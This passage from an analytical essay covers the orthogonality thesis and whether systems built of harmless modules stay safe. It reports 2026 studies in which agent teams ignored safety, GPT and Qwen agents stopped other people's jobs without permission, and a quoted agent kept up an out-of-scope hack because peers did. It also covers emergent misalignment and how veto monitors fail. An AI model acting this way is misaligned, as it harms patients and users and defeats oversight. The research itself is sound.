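*General Purpose Intelligence* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view, but Armstrong limits the thesis to intelligence and final goals instead of reason and morality. Armstrong mainly argues by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that there is some goal, such as maximising paperclips, that no efficient agent could have. They must also believe that a being of unlimited intelligence that wanted paperclips could not design an efficient agent to make them, that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years would also fail, and that no training or evolution could produce such an agent. Few opponents of the thesis would want to defend such very strong claims.

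An online draft of *General purpose intelligence* describes one way to build such an agent from two parts, one clever and one simple. The clever part seeks only reward, and the simple part measures progress towards some goal and gives reward accordingly. The whole system then pursues whatever the simple part measures, much as an employee might write press releases they disagree with for a salary. The clever part might learn to fool the simple one, so the method suits goals that are easy to check.

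The draft also argues against the idea that all advanced AIs would arrive at the same morality. The idea sounds plausible when stated about rational beings, but ridiculous when restated as the claim that all highly efficient algorithms would perform one task. Armstrong quotes a commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works less well against claims about general intelligence, because a chess program never has to reason about hunger.

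A more modest way to deny the thesis is to accept that an intelligent paperclip-maker could exist but predict that it would not last, because any small change in its goal might push it towards the right one. Arbital's answer is that an intelligent agent would protect its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A paperclip-maker would similarly refuse to become kind, because it would then make fewer paperclips. This assumes that the agent can foresee and control changes to its goals. Many people let their goals drift, as Bostrom points out, and an agent might even change a goal on purpose, for example to convince others that it would keep a bargain.

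### If there are moral facts, would an intelligent machine find them?

The best-known case against the thesis starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A general reasoner far more intelligent than any human would discover truths of mathematics and logic, which nobody can see or touch. It would be odd if it missed only moral truths. If it were fully rational, it would stop making paperclips once it understood that suffering matters and paperclips do not.

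Supporters of this argument often use an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom also discusses. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the Tuesday pain will hurt just as much. Parfit thought that this preference was irrational. If so, Hume was wrong, because a desire can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake. The wish to fill the universe with paperclips may then be irrational in the same way.

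They also point out that people have overcome some of their evolved desires by thinking about them. They doubt that imagining a brilliant paperclip-maker proves much. Anyone can also imagine a brilliant mind that denies evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, yet we expect good general reasoners to accept evolution.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues from moral realism that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But it also argues that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that praise and blame depend on this. If an agent can know a moral law and still break it, discovering the law is not enough to make an AI good. The paper's conclusion therefore holds only if "genuine moral agent" excludes an AI that understands morality and ignores it.

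Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational. The man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, because an intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires, or might have a stronger desire for something else. *The domain of orthogonality* argues instead that such facts would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. Both positions are consistent, but they differ over whether general intelligence leads to moral understanding.

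One reason to doubt that a rational system would be good is that reasoning may only make its views more coherent. There could be many coherent sets of values, with nothing to show which is true, so a mind's conclusions would depend on the values it started with. Realists reply that reasoning also lets people grasp truths they had not suspected. That may be true, but failed predictions would help a machine correct its moral beliefs much less than its beliefs about physics. A false belief about frost would eventually make the coffee system's forecasts fail, but they could all come true even if the system falsely believed that the growers' suffering does not matter.

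### Can reason itself bind an agent?

Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant try to derive morality from what it takes to be a reasoning agent. One of Kant's tests is whether everyone could act on the same principle. Suppose the coffee system promises to buy each harvest but cancels whenever the price falls. If every buyer did this, growers would stop believing such promises and the policy would no longer work. The system can therefore follow its policy only by treating itself as an exception, and it has no better claim to be one than any other buyer.

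Armstrong cites a related argument from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which the researcher A. Kornai considered a worthwhile starting point for work on AI morality. Gewirth argues that any agent that pursues goals needs freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent. Every other agent can claim the same right on the same ground, so the first agent must respect their freedom and well-being too or contradict itself. If the argument works, it applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips as much as to a person.

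Gewirth's argument is weakest where it moves from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A ruthless agent could need its freedom, defend it by force and expect everyone else to do the same, yet never claim that others ought to respect it, and it would not be contradicting itself. The argument is stronger against people, who constantly justify themselves to one another, than against the coffee planner, which makes no claims.

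Even a sound argument of this sort would only establish what a rational agent ought to do. A Kantian could still call a system that ignored the argument irrational. Arbital's reply to philosophers who include reasonable goals in the definition of intelligence is that the definition doesn't change the machine. An AI that can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) is just as powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Inconsistency changes a system's conduct only if something in the system detects and removes it, as the coffee system's unnoticed disagreement about the harvest illustrates.

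### Are intelligence and moral thinking entangled?

Moral ability might also come with intelligence for psychological reasons. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that if humans can reconsider whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may depend on each other. If they do, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its other abilities. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, although the clinical cases are mixed.

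The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that moral understanding is different from moral motivation. A superintelligence could give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, while wanting only to make paperclips. Even if it could reconsider that goal, it might have no motive to change it, because doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

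People do revise their goals, and Dung offers two explanations. A person's final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which people don't revise. Or humans and AIs may differ in this respect. The first explanation is not very convincing, since people who go on hunger strike or die for a cause seem to care about something more than food. The possibility that the second is true is enough for Dung's purpose, but it leaves open what any particular AI would do.

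Dung also answers an argument, set out by Olle Häggström in 2018, that a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. The argument assumes that moral realism is true, that people can know moral truths, and that moral internalism is true. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

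Many internalists accept only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But Dung argues that even the strong version offers no reassurance. Everyone agrees that a professor of ethics could say the right things about morality without being motivated to act on them. Strong internalists only deny that this professor is making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if an AI described killing as wrong and then killed everyone by turning them into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

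This is a good reply to Häggström's argument, but it doesn't answer part of Railton's. Railton's claim is about how minds learn. If a system could not become very capable without acquiring some concern for others, the difference between understanding and motivation would not matter. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that the two can be separate in some possible design, even if they could depend closely on each other in brains and in most AI designs.

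Dung accepts that the learning question is open and offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train large models on very simple rewards, such as the score in a video game, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing properly. Training on a pointless reward can evidently produce skill, but nobody has shown that it can produce the broad abilities a superintelligence would have. It is also uncertain whether a system's goal is the reward its developers chose, as Demski and Garrabrant's pizza example illustrates.

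### Knowing what people want and caring about it

As Loosemore's critics argued, an AI may know what its makers meant and not care. In *Orthogonality*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and predict which jokes people will find funny. But it chooses whichever option it calculates will produce the most cubes, so its understanding of ethics and humour would affect its choices only when that understanding helped it produce cubes.

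An assembled system can contain knowledge of ethics, in the sense that one of its modules can produce it on request, even if none of the system's decisions depend on it. The coffee system's language model could probably write a good essay on why it is wrong to exploit people after a frost. If the staff asked it about the plan to wait until the growers are desperate, it might explain clearly what is wrong with the plan. The planner would still choose to wait, because it never receives the language model's answer.

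Writers who worry about self-improving AI argue that programmers can't avoid the problem of giving an AI good values by telling it to adopt them once it is wise enough to know what they are. The programmers have to write that instruction before the AI is wise, so they have to supply a test for "good values" using only their own understanding of ethics. If the test is slightly wrong, the AI may later understand exactly what they should have written and still have no reason to correct it. An instruction that reliably made the AI care about their real intentions would prevent this, but writing one would require solving the original problem.

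Developers now train a language model on huge amounts of human writing before they use human feedback to change its behaviour. The model learns a great deal about what people value from that writing, so nobody has to define kindness in code. This makes the objection about timing less serious than it was in 2013, but the feedback still has to make the model act on what it knows about people's values. Feedback rewards answers that people approve of, so a model could learn to seek approval instead of caring about the people who give it.

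### From possible minds to the ones people build

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a claim about possible minds as a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of switching between three claims: that an intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other. The name may be partly responsible for the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one small poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, though some may have thought the question was about strict logical implication.

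Possibility is a weak claim when there are so many possible minds. Arbital points out that if a million bits describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. The same reasoning would show that a superintelligent AI devoted to the welfare of coffee growers is possible, but that is no reason to expect one. Bostrom and Armstrong were mainly answering people who thought that intelligence guarantees morality, and possibility is enough to refute that view. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the thesis does not settle which goals are easy to give an AI. Their pessimism rests on a separate argument, that training tends to produce strange and unintended preferences.

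There are reasons to expect ability and goals to be somewhat related in the systems people build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions that nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and that modelling social behaviour well might require some real sense of social responsibility. The training method can also link goals to ability. If developers reward an agent only for finishing the video game Minecraft, it usually learns very little, because it almost never finishes. It does much better if they also reward it for exploring and gathering materials. With that method, an agent that values exploring is easier to make competent than one that values only winning, but this relationship does not favour good goals in particular.

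According to another argument, morality emerges in every agent with a goal, because ranking and justifying options is already a form of moral reasoning. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, has to rank its options by how many paperclips they will yield. It may also have to decide whether a large gain would justify a small risk of never making another paperclip. But the author accepts that the final goal can still be arbitrary, and the coffee planner ranks schedules by cost without any concern for growers. So the part of the argument that applies to all possible minds shows only that they must compare ways of reaching their goals.

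The author suggests that if people built an AI with a thousand goals, it would have to weigh so many considerations that it would be slow to do anything drastic. But having many goals would not make an AI slow. A system that adds up weighted scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem, needs about a thousand multiplications to judge an option by a thousand goals. It could compare a million options with a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If the work doubled with each goal, a thousand goals would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, operations, far more than all the computers on Earth could ever perform, but there is no reason to expect doubling. Having many goals might still make an AI safer if some of those goals were good.

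### What each side would have to show

Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that certain final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. Optimists about real AI systems would have to show something weaker, that the methods developers use to make systems capable also tend to make them care about others, or at least make them willing to change a goal when they meet a good argument against it. They would also need some reason to think that the arguments for morality are good enough to persuade a mind that does not already share human concerns.

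Pessimists need evidence that ordinary training often gives capable systems harmful goals, and that developers would fail to notice or correct those goals. It isn't enough to show that a brilliant and ruthless machine could exist.

Researchers could test part of this by training two groups of general systems to trade coffee, rewarding one group for dealing fairly with simulated growers and the other for exploiting them. They could then compare the groups on tasks unrelated to fairness, such as forecasting frost, and repeat the comparison with larger systems. If the exploiters fell further behind as the systems got larger, that would strongly support Railton's idea. If they kept up, the researchers could give the exploiters the best available arguments for fair dealing, stop rewarding either kind of conduct, and see whether they treated the growers any better.

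## Do harmless modules make a harmless system?

A system can do harm without having a bad goal. Engineers who investigate accidents have learned not to assume that a system is safe because each part is harmless when tested alone. The importer's harvest estimator and price predictor have no goals, so neither can try to cheat a grower, but connecting all the modules could still cause harm.

### When every component works

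Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because working components can interact in unsafe ways. Employees can likewise do their jobs reliably and still make an organisation dangerous, if those jobs serve a goal other than safety, such as production.

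The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is close to a pure case of harmless parts making a harmful system. The lander was due to touch down on 3 December 1999, but NASA never heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The software was meant to switch the engines off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. But when the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors briefly and falsely signalled a touchdown. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted two consecutive readings as a landing. It apparently stored the false reading and acted on it later. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reported that the engines probably stopped about 130 feet up, so the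 lander would have hit the ground at about 50 mph.

*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) recounts that engineers already knew about the false signal, but the software requirements did not mention it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that the test plans did not call for a check either, and that nobody repeated the full leg test after correcting the wiring. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed the ways the mission could fail, including this one, but the builder's description of the software's design and testing reassured them.

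The board had little doubt about this cause, but it could not exclude others because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended", so it would be too strong to say that every part worked. But no written requirement covered false signals.

### How harmless parts do harm together

Harm can go unnoticed because each part has too little information to recognise it. Suppose 30 farms in one valley each sell the importer 10 tonnes of coffee a year, and all use a local mill that needs 200 tonnes a year to stay open. The planner finds slightly cheaper coffee elsewhere and cancels the contracts one at a time. After the first cancellation the mill still has 290 tonnes, and after the tenth it has 200. The eleventh cancellation closes the mill, and the 19 farms that still have contracts can no longer process their coffee. No module has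 any information about the mill, so none can tell that the eleventh cancellation is different from the first ten.

A goal can also be lost when one part hands work to another. Suppose the staff tell the language model that the importer must not cancel on growers who have borrowed money against a contract. The language model turns each contract into a form with boxes for tonnes, price and date. The planner receives three correct numbers but not the instruction. NASA had lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in a similar way ten weeks before the lander. Programmers had used imperial units instead of metric ones in the trajectory software, and correct figures became wrong when the next program read them as metric.

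Finally, each part may leave the checking to another. Imagine three reviewers who would each catch 90% of serious mistakes alone. If each relies on the other two and looks carefully only three times in ten, each catches 27%. The chance that all three miss a mistake is then 0.73³, or about 39%, so together they catch fewer mistakes than one careful reviewer would. An added safeguard can even cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues recount that in 1966 a piece of zirconium, an extra safety feature of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

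### Organisations of well-behaved agents

The coffee system's planner could not recognise that a grower had been wronged, even with all the facts. Language models often can, so a team of them might catch one another's lapses. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they do.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to organisations of agents running on the same model. Most of the tests used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals and were based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had achieved through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software that recommends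 news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than the single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 1 to 7 based on the constitution, their proposals scored 2.92 points lower than the single agent's. The single agent refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave the single agent's an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the organisations' 0.38.

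The transcripts show two of the mechanisms above. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, whereas the single agent was given the whole problem. When agents raised concerns, their colleagues didn't answer and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

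The size of the gap depends on the model and the task, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shrank with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

### Which remedies worked

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. Their standard team had one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In the sepsis task, the team wrote a program that decided whether to treat each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the team to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost under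 $1,000. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the team sacrificed.

In teams, safety was more often what suffered, but the size of the gap was hard to predict. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, or about 17 of the 28 patients. On the news task, its gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five. Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 1 point on sepsis and 14 on news. A developer who had tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, could not have predicted the other results.

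The researchers then changed the team. They had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements, or appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. These are the average gains in safety over the standard team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
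| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Combining the document with the lead was the most reliable remedy, and a version with an independent ethics lead also worked best on the consulting tasks.

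Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. When the analysis accounted for these differences, the gap on sepsis fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours could explain 84% of it. On the news task they explained only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

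### When each agent serves someone else

The agents in those teams shared an employer and a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent worked for a different person and all of them drew on one limited resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as percentages of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where it shows the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving anyone else stranded.

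| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent each | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | Giving every agent the same order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter rules for booking urgent patients |

In the budget scenarios, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Failures in the clinic often had causes other than missing information. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end in 80% of cases.

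A fourth set of scenarios involved group meals and trips in which one person had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having received it. Appointing a lead, which had worked for the budget, made little difference here because the teams were failing for a different reason. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded without any change and 47% with a lead. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

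Much of this is poor coordination rather than bad conduct, but some agents also behaved badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can become more effective because some of its members behave worse.

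Agents can also cause harm by being too similar. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment where people and AI agents chose between roads on which traffic slowed as more drivers joined. The agents all ran on the same model, so they reacted alike to a forecast about other drivers and crowded onto the same road. In mixed groups with many agents, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, while agents' journeys averaged 80. Similarly, if rival importers all bought the same price predictor, one frost warning could send them all to the same sellers at once.

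### Does alignment add up?

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as people intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose", so aligning every agent does not guarantee an aligned group. The evidence includes the study by Shen and colleagues and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), in which groups of agents settled on the opposite of the position each took alone. In the conformity study, however, "aligned" means only that an agent keeps to its own default opinion.

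Großmann also quotes an agent from a real incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But Großmann adds that none of the studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, which weakens the inference considerably. Suppose a model attends to every missed patient when it works alone but ignores them when it shares the work with eight other agents. We could describe this as aligned agents forming a misaligned team, or we could say the model was never fully aligned, because it was always disposed to neglect patients in a group and working alone never revealed this. The Opus 4.5 results give the second description some support, since changing the individual model nearly closed the gap in two of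 three settings.

The experiments do refute the weaker claim that agents which behave well when tested alone will also behave well together. Anyone who approves a team because its members passed their individual tests relies on that claim.

Whether perfectly aligned agents would form an aligned group depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. If it means acting well in every situation, including on every team, the group would be aligned almost by definition, but nobody could establish that the agents were perfectly aligned by testing each one alone. If it means having good values, the group might still do harm. For example, two doctors who cannot see each other's records might each prescribe a drug that is safe by itself, and the combination might injure the patient, even though both doctors care about the patient and reason sensibly from what they know.

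### A narrow fault that spreads

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that dividing a system into modules would contain its faults. If the importer trains a module badly for one job, the module might do other jobs badly too.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained finished language models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), later work produced it with medical, financial and extreme-sports data.

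A leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that narrow bad examples make it more likely to imitate the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, labelled a "toxic persona", that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. A little further training on harmless data could reverse the bad behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

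Other researchers have reproduced the effect but consider it more fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples, such as answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misbehaviour fell sharply when the format changed between requests for advice and requests for code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The measured rate is also uncertain, because it can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A narrow fault can evidently spread, but nobody can yet reliably predict when or how far.

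For the coffee system, this matters most in the language model. Suppose the staff train it on letters that hide the worst terms of a contract from growers. The same model fills in the forms for the planner, so it might begin to misreport the growers' replies too. A module's boundary limits which other modules receive its output, but not what it learns from training.

Faults can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. Faults spread this way only if both models start from the same base model or closely matching ones, so the risk is greater for copies of one model than for unrelated modules. Models that talk to each other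 may pass on faults without any retraining. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour while playing competitive games together, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse.

### General agents and narrow parts

All these agents were general language models, which can recognise many kinds of harm. Their teams went wrong partly because that ability went unused. The coffee system's planner and predictor lack that ability, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about systems made of parts like these.

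Diffusion of responsibility can occur only among parts that could take responsibility. A price predictor doesn't check less carefully because a vision system is present, and it can't suppress its own doubts to agree with other modules. But limited information and lost instructions are at least as dangerous among narrow modules as among agents. An agent that learned about the valley's mill might object to the eleventh cancellation, whereas the planner would go ahead unless somebody had included the mill in its calculation.

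Narrow parts are safer in other ways. A module that can output only a price can't invent a claim about a grower or take over another module's work, and it hasn't learned about villains it could imitate. Its behaviour may also be easier to keep constant. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that a generally intelligent agent's values would emerge from interacting with its environment and could change as it learned. If so, a test of such an agent before it joined a team might soon be out of date, while a price predictor stays the same until somebody retrains it.

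The remedies also depend on general ability. The safety lead in the sepsis task could run the whole program, notice the missed patients and rewrite another coder's file. A harvest estimator could not do that, whatever its instructions. The Mars Polar Lander is a closer precedent for the coffee system, because its parts had no values to lose. Engineers could have tested its sensors and engines separately for years without discovering that the software would treat the unfolding of a leg as contact with the ground.

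## Can the arrangement of modules supply good behaviour that they lack?

A small software change would have removed the most likely cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss, without any change to its sensors or engines. The arrangement of modules might likewise make an assembled system safe for growers, even if no module has values. The values would then come from the people who decide which actions to block, which parts check which, and what the penalty is for doing harm. They could carry out those decisions by adding a module that evaluates the others' proposals, dividing the work into roles that check one another, or setting rules and penalties from outside.

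### A module with a veto

The best-known early design for a judging module was for armed robots. In the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin hypothesised that robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it blocks any lethal force that would break the laws of war or the mission's orders.

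The governor turns data from sensors, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area", and compares them with a list of prohibitions and obligations. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so its default is to hold fire. It then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to anyone other than the target. It blocks the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's importance.

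In simulated tests, a drone's main software ordered an attack on every enemy it identified, and a separate module, the governor, could block or adjust the attack. When the drone found soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. When it found a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, the governor chose a point to release the weapon that spared both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi. The main software still ordered both attacks, so any restraint came from how the modules were arranged.

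The rule that protected the cemetery applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. If the map leaves out the cemetery, the governor permits the attack even though its code has worked correctly. The design assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately, but doing so is a large part of what makes restraint in war difficult.

A judging module can stop only what it can recognise as harmful from the information it receives. A rule against unfair prices would let the coffee system cancel the eleventh contract in the valley, because the price is fair and the rule does not cover the mill. The staff could add a rule about the mill, but only if they already knew that it needed 200 tonnes a year. Harm can also result from steps that each look innocent. Großmann imagines hackers who ask an AI to explain the architecture of unfamiliar software, interpret its logs and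 adapt some code. A judging module that saw one request at a time might reasonably allow all of them.

A language model could replace the list of rules, and it would recognise many harms that nobody had listed. It would still need the facts, and it would sometimes be wrong. Its mistakes matter more if the planner can keep trying, as in Arkin's design, where the governor reports blocked attacks so that the robot can make a new plan. Suppose the coffee planner has 100 harmful schedules that are cheaper than any decent one, and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing the harm in each. If the planner submits them cheapest first until one passes, the chance that a harmful one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the planner has no intention to deceive anyone.

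A veto also works best where doing nothing is safe. A drone that wrongly holds fire at least doesn't kill a bystander, but if a judge wrongly blocks a purchase, a grower is left with unsold coffee. Inaction can also hurt patients, and Arkin told Robohub that the architecture was meant to work beyond the battlefield and that a version for health care already existed.

### Roles that check one another

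Many organisations avoid relying on a single judge. Auditors check accounts that other people prepared, and reviewers assess papers they did not write. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built a team of language model agents on this principle to write documents. Its three main roles have access to different information:

| Role | Task | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes the draft | Sources, assignment, earlier feedback |
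| Corroborator | Checks every factual claim | Sources, assignment, draft |
| Critic | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 | Assignment and draft only |

If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer. Otherwise it goes to the Critic, where it usually needs a score of 85 to pass. The Critic can't read the sources, because someone who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. A human reviewer with the same instructions could look at the sources anyway, but the software gives the Critic no way to retrieve them. Restricting information is less dangerous here than it was in the valley, because the Corroborator sees both the sources and the draft.

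Waites ran 474 small projects, of which 327 finished, 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and found at least one unsupported claim in 381 of them, or 52%. In the 98 projects with complete records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

In the most interesting case, the Composer was given an impossible task: to summarise the themes of a body of research using only the titles, authors and snippets in a list of search results. It invented the themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. In the second, it pointed out the problem but offered nothing to assess. In the third, it only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. In the fourth, it refused to invent a summary and proposed four alternatives. This draft scored 85.

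Waites presents these results as a reason to run controlled experiments, and they are weak evidence that the roles themselves improved anything. The system was not compared with one agent doing all the jobs, or with a version whose Critic could read the sources. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but a Corroborator that tossed a coin would produce a similar split, and no panel of experts checked its verdicts. The gain in quality is equally hard to interpret, because the scores came from the system's own Critic and a project normally ended once its score was high enough. The last score would therefore tend to be higher than the first even if the drafts stayed the same and the Critic's scores varied at random.

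The system also drafted the paper about itself, including the evaluation, under Waites's direction. People supervised every project. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so the Corroborator may share some of the Composer's blind spots. As with majority voting, a second opinion adds less when it comes from the same source as the first.

The Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, although Waites describes the refusal as behaviour that nobody had instructed. Anthropic also trains Claude models to follow a published constitution. The roles may have usefully brought out honesty the agents were already disposed to show, rather than supplying honesty they lacked.

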